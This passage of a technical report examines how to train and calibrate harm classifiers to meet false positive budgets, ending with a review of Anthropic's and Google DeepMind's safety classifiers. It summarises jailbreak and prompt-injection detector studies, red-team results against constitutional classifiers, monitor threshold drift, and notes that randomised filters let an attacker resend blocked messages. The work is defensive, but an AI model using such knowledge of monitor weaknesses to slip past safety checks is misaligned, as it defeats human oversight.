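With λ = 0, every item counts equally and the result is ordinary logistic regression. With λ = 10 and c = 0.15, an item at the threshold has a weight of 1, one at 0.05 has 0.90, and one at 0.65 has 0.08. λ is chosen by cross-validation. The two-stage spam filter uses a similar but cruder weighting, with a weight of 0 below its first cut and 1 above it.

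The early tests used data from banks. *Scorecard construction with unbalanced class sizes* (Vinciotti and Hand, 2003) compared local fitting with ordinary logistic regression on 21,618 personal loans, 782 credit card customers and 6,892 customers who had fallen behind on a loan. About one customer in ten was a bad risk in each dataset. Local fitting generally had lower costs across the range of thresholds.

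Karapanagiotis and colleagues studied medical decisions whose thresholds come from practice. Doctors at a Cambridge hospital discuss chemotherapy with breast cancer patients if it would raise their chance of surviving ten years by 3 to 5 percentage points. If chemotherapy reduces the risk of death by 22%, patients gain 3 points when their risk is 14% (3/22) and 5 points when it is 23% (5/22). The researchers trained models on 4,718 patients and tested them on 3,810 others. Local weights helped most at c = 0.15, where the gain was equivalent to 3.6 more correctly treated patients per 1,000 with no increase in unnecessary treatment. In a second application, to heart surgery, local weighting beat ordinary logistic regression at a threshold of 10% but not at 20%.

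Local weighting also changed the model's coefficients. In the breast cancer data, it made the association between the number of affected lymph nodes and death much stronger, and the range of plausible values for that coefficient overlapped with the ordinary model's by only 3%.

Even so, both papers applied the threshold c directly to the ordinary model's estimates, and neither tried adjusting the threshold for that model. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from correcting poor calibration, which the platform or the hospital could have done more easily by moving the threshold. The spam study's comparison at equal false positive rates was stricter.

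Two simulations in *Tailored Bayes* are relevant to moderation. In one, the true boundaries were curved, so no linear model was correct. The locally weighted linear model still did as well as or better than a flexible model built from many decision trees when 10% or 30% of items were positive, which suggests that using a more flexible model doesn't always remove the need to aim at the threshold. In the other, some training items with high values of both features had the wrong label. Ordinary logistic regression deteriorated faster as mislabelling increased, while local weighting stayed close to the best possible result for thresholds below 0.5 with up to 15% of items mislabelled. Wrong labels far from the threshold do less damage because local weighting gives them little weight.

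### When weighting still finds the wrong rule

Training with weighted log loss can fail to find a rule that the model can represent. In the previous section's example of reported messages, a platform with c = 0.35 should block only bland messages (x = 1). A logistic model whose score falls as x rises could do that, but training with cost-weighted log loss doesn't find it.

Harmful messages get a weight of 0.65 and harmless ones 0.35. A logistic model with one feature, x, has a positive slope whenever the average x is higher among harmful messages than among all messages. Here the weighted averages are 2.56 and 2.51, so the score still rises with x. The fitted scores are about 0.31, 0.35 and 0.39, all below 0.5, so the platform blocks nothing and misses the available gain of 0.010.

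At c = 0.20, the weighted model is no improvement either. It scores bland messages at 0.499, just under the threshold, and blocks the other two kinds. The unweighted model made the same decisions with a threshold of 0.20, so the gain is the same 0.015. Moving the threshold on the unweighted scores achieved a gain of 0.060.

Log loss does not penalize mistakes in proportion to their cost. At c = 0.35, a wrong decision costs 0.10 for each bland message and 0.30 for each message with mild swearing (x = 2), which are the distances between the true probabilities and c. The second mistake is therefore three times as costly as the first, but in weighted log loss the penalty for having to put a message on the wrong side of 0.5 is about 14 times as large. As a result, training is too ready to misclassify bland messages in order to classify those with mild swearing correctly.

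Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov studied this problem in general in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021). A surrogate loss is a smooth or convex function that training minimizes in place of the actual loss from decisions. Earlier theorems had shown that minimizing common surrogate losses leads to the best decisions, but only if one of the allowed classifiers gets every decision right. Kitagawa and colleagues proved that when none does, the hinge loss used in support vector machines still ranks the allowed decision rules correctly, but the other usual losses, including log loss, squared loss and the loss used in boosting, do not.

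For a score s with a cut at zero, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s) for a harmful item and max(0, 1 + s) for a harmless one. As long as s stays between −1 and 1, both are straight lines. With cost weights, minimizing the total is then the same as maximizing the sum of each kind's gain from blocking multiplied by its score. For the three kinds of message at c = 0.35, that sum is

0.010 · s₁ − 0.090 · s₂ − 0.030 · s₃.

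Scores of 1, −1 and −1 give 0.130, and scoring everything at −1 gives 0.110. So if the model may use any function that never increases with x, minimizing hinge loss gives the right rule, which blocks only x = 1.

But if the score must be a straight line in x, s₂ has to lie halfway between s₁ and s₃. A line from 1 to −1 passes through 0 at x = 2 and gives only 0.040, so the best choice is −1 everywhere, and the platform again blocks nothing. Kitagawa and colleagues found the same failure in their own example with three values of x. Their guarantee for hinge loss requires that the model can represent each allowed rule as a step, with a score of 1 for everything the rule blocks and −1 for everything else. It also requires that moving the cut never produces a rule outside the allowed set. Monotone functions meet both conditions, but a probe produces linear scores, which fail the first.

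Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, are more optimistic about weighted logistic regression. They show how to derive the weights from any table of costs, including costs that vary from item to item, and prove that the method leads to the best decisions if the model is flexible enough. One of the two parts of their bound on the regret comes from random error and shrinks as the data grow, at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n. It shrinks faster if few items have a true probability close to c.

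The other part depends on the approximation error, the difference between the lowest weighted loss the model can reach and the lowest any function could reach. More data doesn't reduce it. In the worst case, the bound for log loss grows with the square root of this error, while the bound for hinge loss grows in proportion to it. An approximation error of 0.01 therefore contributes 0.1 to the first bound and 0.01 to the second, apart from constant factors. Babii and colleagues recommend weighted logistic regression for noisy problems in which random error is the larger part. The three kinds of message are the opposite case, because the data is unlimited and the model is badly wrong.

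### Do the weights survive in large networks?

All these effects depend on the model having to make compromises, which a large neural network can avoid by fitting all its training labels. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested the effect of weighting in such networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*

In their main experiment, they trained a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 5,000 training images of each. They used 17 weightings, from counting cats 256 times as much as dogs to the reverse. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship between the two. They then combined nine runs at each weighting into one model by majority vote, and on average 82% of these models agreed on a test image. Individual runs that differed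 only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time.

Once a network classifies items correctly, the effect of weighting errors by their cost fades as training continues, because of the shape of log loss. A correctly classified item with a log-odds margin of m has a loss of roughly e^(−m). Counting the item ten times multiplies this loss by 10, which has the same effect as reducing m by ln 10, or 2.3. Weighting one class tenfold therefore pushes its margin to be 2.3 larger than the other class's. If the margins are 5 and 7.3, the boundary is 59% of the way from the more heavily weighted class to the other. But training keeps increasing both margins, because larger ones always reduce the loss a little more. By the time they reach 50 and 52.3, the boundary is at 51%, almost in the middle. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provides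 a formal theory of why the weights' effect fades.

The same reasoning explains the exceptions. L2 regularization penalizes large parameters, which keeps the margins from growing indefinitely, and in Byrd and Lipton's experiments it restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the size of the parameters and restored none of it. How far a weight of 10 moves the boundary therefore depends on the strength of the regularization, which developers normally choose for other reasons.

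The effect did not return when Byrd and Lipton reversed 5% of the training labels. This should have made some errors unavoidable, but the network memorized the wrong labels. Removing examples had a different result from giving them less weight. Training on fewer images of one class shifted predictions towards the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back. Elkan had treated removing examples and reducing their weight as interchangeable ways to apply one formula. In a network that fits all its training data, a message can still affect where the boundary lies when its weight is cut to a tenth, but not when it is deleted.

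The experiment closest to guard models used BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. The effect of the weights faded there too, but with the more extreme weights, the predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four passes. At that point the weights still have an effect, and its size depends on when training stops. BERT is tiny by current standards, and the effect could fade sooner in a larger model that fits its training set faster. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also treats early stopping as part of how weighting works in deep networks.

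Probes can have this problem too, even though they are simple. A linear classifier with d features and a constant can perfectly separate almost any d + 1 examples, however they are labelled. A probe on 4,000 activations with 3,000 training prompts will therefore fit all of them, and without regularization its cost weights will gradually lose their effect, as they do in a deep network. With 300,000 prompts and some overlap between harmful and harmless ones, the probe cannot separate them all, so the weights affect which errors it makes.

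### What weighting does to the scores

Medical researchers have a separate objection, which concerns the accuracy of predicted probabilities. They often reweight or resample their data because the outcome is rare, but they need accurate probabilities because a doctor may discuss a 5% risk with a patient. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) examined the practice with logistic regression and simulations. According to a summary of this research in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction*, resampling can badly distort the probabilities even when the model ranks patients no better, and moving the threshold sometimes achieves similar gains without the distortion. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after heart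 surgery, reports the same pattern of overestimated risks with no improvement in the area under the ROC curve. It also cites a review that found mixed effects for cost-sensitive learning.

The distortion follows from the formula for q_w. With c = 0.1, a message with a 1% chance of being harmful scores 0.08, and one with a 10% chance scores 0.50. A reviewer who reads these scores as probabilities will greatly overestimate the chance of harm. If the weighting is known, subtracting ln[(1 − c)/c] from the log-odds removes most of the error. Recalibrating on unweighted data corrects both this error and any further distortion.

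A worse mistake, which many people make, is to choose weights simply to make the two classes equally large. Vinciotti and Hand pointed out that this confuses how common a class is with how serious its errors are. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, training on equal classes and using a threshold of 0.5 amounts to blocking every message with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. That is right only for a platform that considers missing a harmful message 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

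The clinical and Hotmail results are compatible. A logistic model with a few well-chosen medical measurements may be close enough to correct that weighting only shifts its constant, while weighting can change the ranking more in a filter with thousands of words and strong regularization. A platform with a false positive budget can ignore the distorted probabilities, but it has no c from which to calculate the weights, so it also has to use held-out data to tune a factor like the tenfold weight on good mail.

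## How can a classifier be made to meet a false positive budget?

A platform can make any classifier meet a false positive budget by setting the threshold high enough. The hard part is catching as much harm as possible within the budget. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson problem, which is to find the rule with the highest recall among all rules with a false positive rate of at most α.

Let f₁(x) be the share of harmful items that have features x, and f₀(x) the share of harmless items that have them. Blocking everything with features x adds f₁(x) to recall and uses f₀(x) of the budget. The likelihood ratio, f₁(x)/f₀(x), is therefore the recall gained per unit of budget. The best rule blocks items in order of this ratio, from highest to lowest, until the budget runs out. Any other rule blocks some items while letting through others with a higher ratio, so swapping them would increase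 recall without using more of the budget.

If π is the overall share of harmful items, Bayes' rule gives

f₁(x)/f₀(x) = [p(x)/(1 − p(x))] · [(1 − π)/π].

The second factor is the same for every item, so sorting by the likelihood ratio gives the same order as sorting by p(x). A platform with a false positive budget should therefore block items whose true probability is above a single cutoff, just like a platform with a cost threshold. Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, proved this for any performance measure based on the counts of correct and incorrect decisions, as long as correcting a mistake never makes the measure worse. The platform may have to choose at random which items exactly at the cutoff to block, because blocking all of them could exceed the budget.

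A misspecified score can put items in the wrong order, and then no cut on it gives the best rule. In the earlier example of user-reported messages, bland messages were the most likely to be harmful:

| | Bland (x = 1) | Mild swearing (x = 2) | Most explicit (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of harm | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Share of all harmful messages | 18.75% | 6.25% | 75% |
| Share of all harmless messages | 7.2% | 37.5% | 55.3% |
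| Likelihood ratio | 2.6 | 0.17 | 1.4 |

With a budget of 10%, the best rule blocks all bland messages and a random 5% of the most explicit ones, for a recall of 22.5%. The logistic model trained on log loss ranks explicit messages highest. Blocking all of them would produce a false positive rate of 55%, so any fixed threshold within the budget blocks nothing. The same model with a score that fell as x rose could block all bland messages and reach a recall of about 19%. Which score is better depends on the budget, because at 60% the falling score would catch only 25% of harm and the rising score 75%.

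### Training on the left end of the ROC curve

The area under the whole ROC curve (AUC) is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. The rising score has an AUC of 0.57, and the falling score has an AUC of 0.43, which is worse than chance. A developer who chose between them by AUC would pick the rising score, which catches nothing within a 10% false positive budget.

Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0 and α. Dividing it by α gives the average recall in that range. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) reports this average for detectors of AI-written text, with α = 5%. For the reported messages and α = 10%, assuming random blocking within each kind of message, the average is 6.8% for the rising score and 12.0% for the falling one, so partial AUC is correctly higher for the falling score.

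To train on partial AUC, a developer needs a formula that depends on the individual scores. AUC equals the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. Partial AUC divided by α is the same probability when the harmless item comes from the top-scoring share α of harmless items. With n₊ harmful and n₋ harmless training items, and k = α · n₋, the objective is to maximize

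(1/(n₊ · k)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[sᵢ > sⱼ],

where i runs over all harmful items, j runs over the k harmless items with the highest scores, and 1[sᵢ > sⱼ] is 1 if the harmful item scores higher and 0 otherwise. With 100,000 harmless items and a 1% budget, only the 1,000 highest-scoring ones count. The other 99,000 have no influence unless their scores rise.

The step 1[sᵢ > sⱼ] is flat except at the jump, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so developers replace it with a smooth penalty on sⱼ − sᵢ. They also have to keep updating the list of top-scoring harmless items as the model learns, whereas the two-stage spam filter from the previous section discarded easy items only once. Strict budgets make this harder because neural networks learn from small batches. A batch with 500 harmless items contains about five from the top 1%, but usually none from the top 0.1%.

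Researchers have worked on these difficulties for years, and *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025) cites methods ranging from support vector machines to deep networks. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) deals with training sets that contain known harmful items and unlabelled items, but none confirmed harmless. It cites cybersecurity as a field that needs low false positive rates, because false alarms about harmless software disrupt users' and operators' work.

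Partial AUC still averages recall over a range of false positive rates. A platform that will operate at a false positive rate of 1% doesn't benefit from extra recall at 0.1%, but partial AUC weights recall at both rates equally. A classifier can also have a respectable partial AUC up to a false positive rate of 10% and catch almost nothing at 5%, if its recall rises sharply just above 5%.

### Training with a constraint

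Another method builds the budget into training. Eban, Schain and colleagues (2016) developed this method in *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* for maximizing recall at a given precision, and noted that it also applies to recall at a given false positive rate.

Let z be an item's score minus the threshold, so the system blocks items with z above zero. As before, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z) for a harmful item and max(0, 1 + z) for a harmless one. It is never smaller than the number of mistakes it stands for, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one. If H₊ and H₋ are the average hinge losses on harmful and harmless items, the problem is to minimize H₊ while keeping H₋ at or below α. Training turns this into a single objective,

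H₊ + λ · (H₋ − α),

where λ is a multiplier that cannot fall below zero. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust the model and the threshold slightly to reduce the objective.
2. Change λ in proportion to H₋ − α, so that it rises while the model is over budget and falls while the model is under it.

For any fixed λ, this is ordinary cost weighting. If there are 1,000 harmless items for every harmful one and λ = 50, each harmless item counts 0.05 times as much as a harmful one, which corresponds to c of about 0.05. Adjusting λ is therefore a search for the weights that the budget implies. Eban and colleagues extend the method to a range of the ROC curve by giving each of several false positive rates its own threshold and multiplier.

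The hinge loss can make the constraint much too strict. With a 1% budget and 1,000 harmless items, the losses can total at most 10. A single harmless item with z = 9 uses up that whole total, although it is only one false positive. A harmless item with z = −0.5 adds 0.5 even though the system correctly lets it through.

*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a method called the proxy-Lagrangian. It still updates the model's parameters using the hinge loss, because that step needs a gradient, but it updates λ using the actual share of harmless items that the model flags.

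With neural networks, the alternating steps may also go back and forth between solutions without settling. Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture of models can come close to the best solution, and that with one constraint the mixture needs at most two models. For example, if one model flags 0.5% of harmless items and the other flags 2%, using the second for a random third of decisions gives an average of 1%. Random decisions are awkward for moderation because two users could send the same message and get different results, and an attacker could resend a blocked message until it got through. Cotter and colleagues also offer a version that produces a single model, but without the guarantee.

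Constraints are easier to combine than penalties because a 1% limit means the same thing however many other limits are added, whereas adding one penalty can change the effect of another. A platform could therefore set a separate false positive budget for each language, or limit how many decisions may change when a new model replaces the old one.

The loss still limits a classifier trained under a constraint. Adjusting the multiplier can give the right weights for a budget, but even the right weights may not lead to the right rule, as the example of the reported messages showed in the previous section.

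### Measured gains

No published safety classifier for language models appears to use partial AUC or a false positive constraint in its training loss. The closest is *SALLIE* (2026), which detects jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in a model's input). Its developers chose the configuration and threshold that missed the fewest attacks on validation data while keeping the false positive rate below 0.1%. The budget therefore affected which trained version they kept, but not how they trained it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also evaluates detectors at low false positive rates.

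For text, the most relevant measured gains still come from the two-stage spam filter from 2006, which missed about 18% to 25% less spam. It has the same aim as partial AUC but doesn't optimize that measure directly.

All the gains Eban and colleagues report are for images. In their main comparison, a network sorted small photographs into ten classes. The table shows the improvement, in percentage points, from training the network for each target.

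| Target | Gain over ordinary training | Gain over training on the whole ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 70% recall | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Precision at 95% recall | 24.1 | 0.8 |
| Recall at 70% precision | 12.7 | −0.2 |
| Recall at 95% precision | 36.6 | 1.9 |

Nearly all of the large gains over ordinary training came from switching to a loss that ranks images. A ranking loss that gives no priority to any part of the ROC curve did almost as well as one aimed at the specific target, which added at most 1.9 points, for the strict target of 95% precision. Ordinary training here also used a loss that makes the ten classes compete with one another, unlike the training of a yes-or-no harm classifier. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, training for the area under the precision-recall curve raised that area from 82.2% to 83.3%.

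### Choosing the threshold from held-out items

Even constrained training can guarantee the budget only on the training data. To meet it on new traffic, a platform has to choose the threshold using harmless items it kept out of training.

The simple method from the first section, which sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 harmless scores for a 1% budget, meets the budget only on average. Tong, Feng and Li simulated a similar rule 1,000 times with a 5% budget in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). Only about half of the thresholds met the budget, and cross-validation did no better.

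Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, found a similar spread with a detector for watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals in AI-written text. They randomly split 1,000 unmarked texts 20 times, each time using 200 to set a threshold for a 5% budget and measuring the false positive rate on the other 800. The rates ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, close to the 1.7 that chance alone would produce.

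Tong and colleagues' solution is to leave a safety margin. Suppose a platform sorts n held-out harmless scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as its threshold. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless traffic exceeds. The platform goes over budget only if its threshold is below t, which requires at least k of the n held-out scores to be below t. Each score is below t with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the probability of going over budget is at most

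Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(n, j) · (1 − α)^j · α^(n−j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The platform picks the smallest k for which this sum is no more than δ, the risk it is willing to accept. For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05.

The safest available choice is the highest score, k = n. The sum then has only one term, (1 − α)^n, the probability that all n scores are below t. If even this is above δ, no threshold from the sample is safe enough. The platform therefore needs

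n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

To have 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) of meeting a 1% false positive budget (α = 0.01), the platform needs at least 299 harmless items, because ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 2.9957/0.01005 = 298.1. For a 0.1% budget, it needs 2,995. At 95% confidence, the number needed is approximately 3/α.

These are minimums, and they are expensive in recall because the threshold has to be as high as the highest harmless score in the sample. With more items, the platform can tolerate some false positives in the sample:

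| Budget | Held-out harmless items | Number equal to the budget | Number allowed above the threshold, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3 | 0 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 83 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | 83 |

With 1,000 harmless items and a 1% budget, the threshold is the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. The expected false positive rate is then 0.5%, half the budget. With 10,000 harmless items, it rises to 0.84%, so collecting more of them can increase recall without changing the model.

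The guarantee doesn't depend on the model or on how the developer trained it. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package that extends the method to several classes ranked by importance, says the same of its own guarantees. According to *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), the training set also has no minimum size. A badly trained classifier will still meet the budget, but with low recall.

Labelling errors matter more. If five of the 1,000 "harmless" messages are really threats, they may well get the five highest scores, and the threshold will then be the score of an obvious threat. The platform would stay within its budget but catch very little. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that mislabelled data can make the method too cautious, and corrects for this by lowering the threshold. A platform with a strict budget may find it simpler to have people check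 the highest-scoring held-out items, since only those affect the threshold.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration converts a new item's score s into a p-value:

p = (1 + the number of held-out harmless scores at or above s)/(n + 1).

The p-value measures how unusual the score would be for a harmless item, not the probability that the item is harmless. The platform flags the item if p is at most α. If the new harmless item and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the probability of a false positive is at most α.

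With 1,000 held-out items and α = 1%, the system flags an item if at most nine held-out scores are at or above its own, which is the same as the tenth-highest rule. The conformal guarantee is weaker than that of Tong and colleagues because it holds only on average over the samples the platform might have drawn. With 1,000 items, the true false positive rate will exceed 1% in about 46% of samples. But the conformal method needs only 99 harmless items for a 1% budget and 999 for a 0.1% budget. A platform that has to promise a regulator or customer that it will stay within its budget should use Tong and colleagues' method.

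*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal calibration with a false positive budget of 1% on three models that scored emails as legitimate or malicious. The malicious category included ordinary spam. The researchers used 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and 3,911 others for testing. For comparison, they set ordinary thresholds on a separate validation set.

| Model | False positive rate, ordinary threshold | False positive rate, conformal | Recall, ordinary threshold | Recall, conformal |
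|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Claude lost 6.3 points of recall at the lower false positive rate. Both prompted models lost more recall than BERT because their scores were coarse. Claude gave only 11 different scores across all the emails, and GPT-4o only 10, so there were only a few places to set a threshold. GPT-4o's threshold had to be set where it flagged only 0.1% of legitimate emails, because the next looser one flagged more than 1%. Recalibrating the scores with temperature scaling or isotonic regression did not change either prompted model's false positive rate or recall. But when Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random, averaging three runs instead of using one raised recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, with a false positive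 rate of about 0.5% in both cases.

Claude's drop in false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% probably overstates the benefit of the conformal method. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so chance can't explain why the ordinary threshold missed its 1% target by three points. More likely, many emails had the same score, and the ordinary method flagged every email tied at the cutoff. If so, a simple rule against flagging any tied group that would exceed the budget would have worked about as well.

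### When traffic differs from the calibration sample

All of these guarantees assume that the harmless items in deployment resemble those in the calibration sample. Bista and colleagues show that if the two distributions differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of items), the false positive rate is at most α + ε, where α is the budget. Strict budgets are much more fragile, because an ε of one percentage point could double a 1% false positive rate but multiply a 0.1% rate by eleven.

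Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT to a 1% false positive rate on legitimate emails from one source, but the rate was 2.1% when they tested it on emails from another. Claude stayed within the 1% budget whichever source they used for calibration.

A threshold that meets the budget on one set of chatbot prompts can exceed it on another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set thresholds for seven safety monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another such collection. Thresholds high enough to flag only 1% of the LMSYS prompts flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts. Both collections consist of real users' prompts, but 46% of the WildChat sample was in English, compared with 79% of the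 LMSYS sample.

Curated prompts are less reliable than real users' prompts for calibrating a classifier to a false positive budget. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) calibrated jailbreak detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a set of instructions written for training language models. One detector, MTK, compares a language model's internal response to a new prompt with its responses to known harmful and harmless prompts. With a 5% false positive budget, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the language model. Sampling error from using only 200 prompts could raise the rate to about 9%, but not this high. Calibrating on real users' prompts instead lowered the rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%.

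A threshold that produces no false positives in calibration can still produce many on new data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents that handle email. It flags replies that copy too much from earlier messages, which can be a sign that a malicious instruction is spreading from one agent to the next. Xiao set a threshold for each of two language models, and neither threshold flagged any of the 192 harmless calibration replies. On 192 new harmless replies to differently worded requests, with source messages in different formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other.

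The formula of Tong and colleagues would have guaranteed a false positive rate of at most 1.5%, with 95% confidence, if the new replies had resembled the old ones. Both sets had the same mix of tasks, and half of the requests in each asked the agent to quote a message or reuse a template. But the wording of the requests and the format of the source messages changed, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A threshold can therefore fail on new traffic even when the calibration sample covers the right kinds of task.

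### What drift does to a classifier trained for a narrow region

A small change in the false positive rate can change recall sharply. For one type of jailbreak against Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK's recall was 11% at a false positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. A platform that raises its threshold to bring false positives back within budget could therefore lose most of its protection against a particular attack.

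Optimizing partial AUC over a narrow range of false positive rates teaches a classifier to separate harmful items from the harmless ones that scored highest in training. On new traffic, the highest-scoring harmless items may be ones that training ignored because they were rare or had low scores. Moving the threshold then restores the false positive rate but not the recall.

Suppose the platform in the earlier example trained its classifier to block bland messages, the better choice for a 10% budget. The platform then starts to filter all messages, not just the ones users report. Harmful messages keep the same mix, but 60% of harmless messages are now bland, 32% contain mild swearing and 8% are very explicit. The classifier now flags 60% of harmless messages. Because bland messages have the highest score, the platform can meet its budget only with a threshold that blocks nothing.

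The model trained on log loss ranks explicit messages highest, which made it useless within the old budget. With the new traffic, it can block all explicit messages, which catches 75% of harm at a false positive rate of 8%. This model needs only a new threshold, while the specialized classifier needs retraining.

This example is extreme, and a drifting threshold doesn't always favor the general model. None of these studies of drift compared a classifier trained for a narrow region with an ordinary one, so the typical loss is unknown. Thresholds that met the budget on LMSYS flagged as little as 0.2% of WildChat, and those set on WildChat flagged up to 3.6% of LMSYS. A developer who expects similar drift would still be safer training for rates from about 0.2% to 4% than only for the budgeted 1%. A wider range also reduces the possible gain, because the training is less specialized.

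Whatever the training method, the platform has to set the threshold again whenever the model changes. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new model, then calibrating it on fresh legitimate items. Between updates, the platform can watch the share of all traffic that it flags, which requires no labels. If that share jumps, say from 1% to 3%, reviewers can check a sample of the flagged items to see whether the cause is an attack or a new kind of harmless message.

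## How do current AI safety classifiers perform at their thresholds?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described in detail how they train the classifiers that guard their chatbots. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's first system, which blocks prompts and replies that could help someone make chemical weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Cunningham and colleagues described its successor a year later. Kramár and colleagues described the Gemini probes, which are designed to detect help with cyberattacks.

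| | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Two fine-tuned copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for prompts and one for replies | A linear probe, then a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 for suspicious exchanges | Small neural networks that read activations from one middle layer |
| Labels | Synthetic, from written rules | Synthetic; for the probe, the scores of a larger classifier | Experts' labels, synthetic conversations and ordinary traffic |
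| Training loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, with more weight on high-scoring passages in the probe | Cross-entropy |
| Choice of threshold | Most jailbreaks caught within false positive limits | 0.1% of WildChat conversations refused, in the main comparisons | Lowest weighted error on validation data |
| Measured rate | Refusals up 0.38 points on production traffic | 0.05% of production traffic flagged | 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts flagged |

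None of these losses includes the threshold or a false positive budget. The developers considered the threshold later, when they calibrated the scores and chose among trained models. At Anthropic, the threshold also had some influence on the training data.

### Anthropic's first system

The written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model writes prompts and replies for each kind, so the rule behind each example determines its label. The classifier for prompts is a language model that learns to complete a sentence saying whether the conversation is harmful. The classifier for replies has to work while the chatbot is still writing, so it scores the reply again after every token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the sum of the cross-entropy at every token, measured against the label of the complete reply.

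When a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the reply and cannot undo that decision. To account for this in the loss, Sharma, Tong and colleagues gradually replaced each token's own score with the highest score so far in the reply, over the first three quarters of training. The loss therefore reflects how the system applies a threshold, but not the threshold's value.

After training, the researchers tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. Compared with the unguarded chatbot, the false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, a test for excessive refusals. On single-turn WildChat prompts, the limit was 5%.

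The resulting system blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of types not used in training, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That increase is only about 19 more refusals, so the true rise could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.55 points.

The paper's best-known result comes from a different operating point. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, human testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of dangerous questions. They were testing a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version with the same rules had a false positive rate of about 1.7%, and the 0.38-point figure comes from a third version, with narrower rules that cover only chemical weapons. Nobody had run the human test on either later version.

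The average flag rate over all traffic is also a poor measure of how often a filter flags the people most likely to trigger it. The chemical weapons classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test at the level of graduate research. They blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry conversations, in addition to the 3.6% that the chatbot itself refused.

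The threshold did affect the choice of training data. Adding synthetic examples of permitted content improved detection by more than 40%, probably because it lowered the scores of the harmless prompts that determine the threshold. In preliminary experiments, the developers also identified harmless topics that an earlier version refused too often, wrote rules for those topics and retrained the classifier. The new examples therefore came from topics where harmless items scored above the threshold. This is a mild form of threshold-specific training, loosely similar to the second stage of the 2006 spam filter. The paper reports that this process reduced false positives but gives no figure.

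### The 2026 successor

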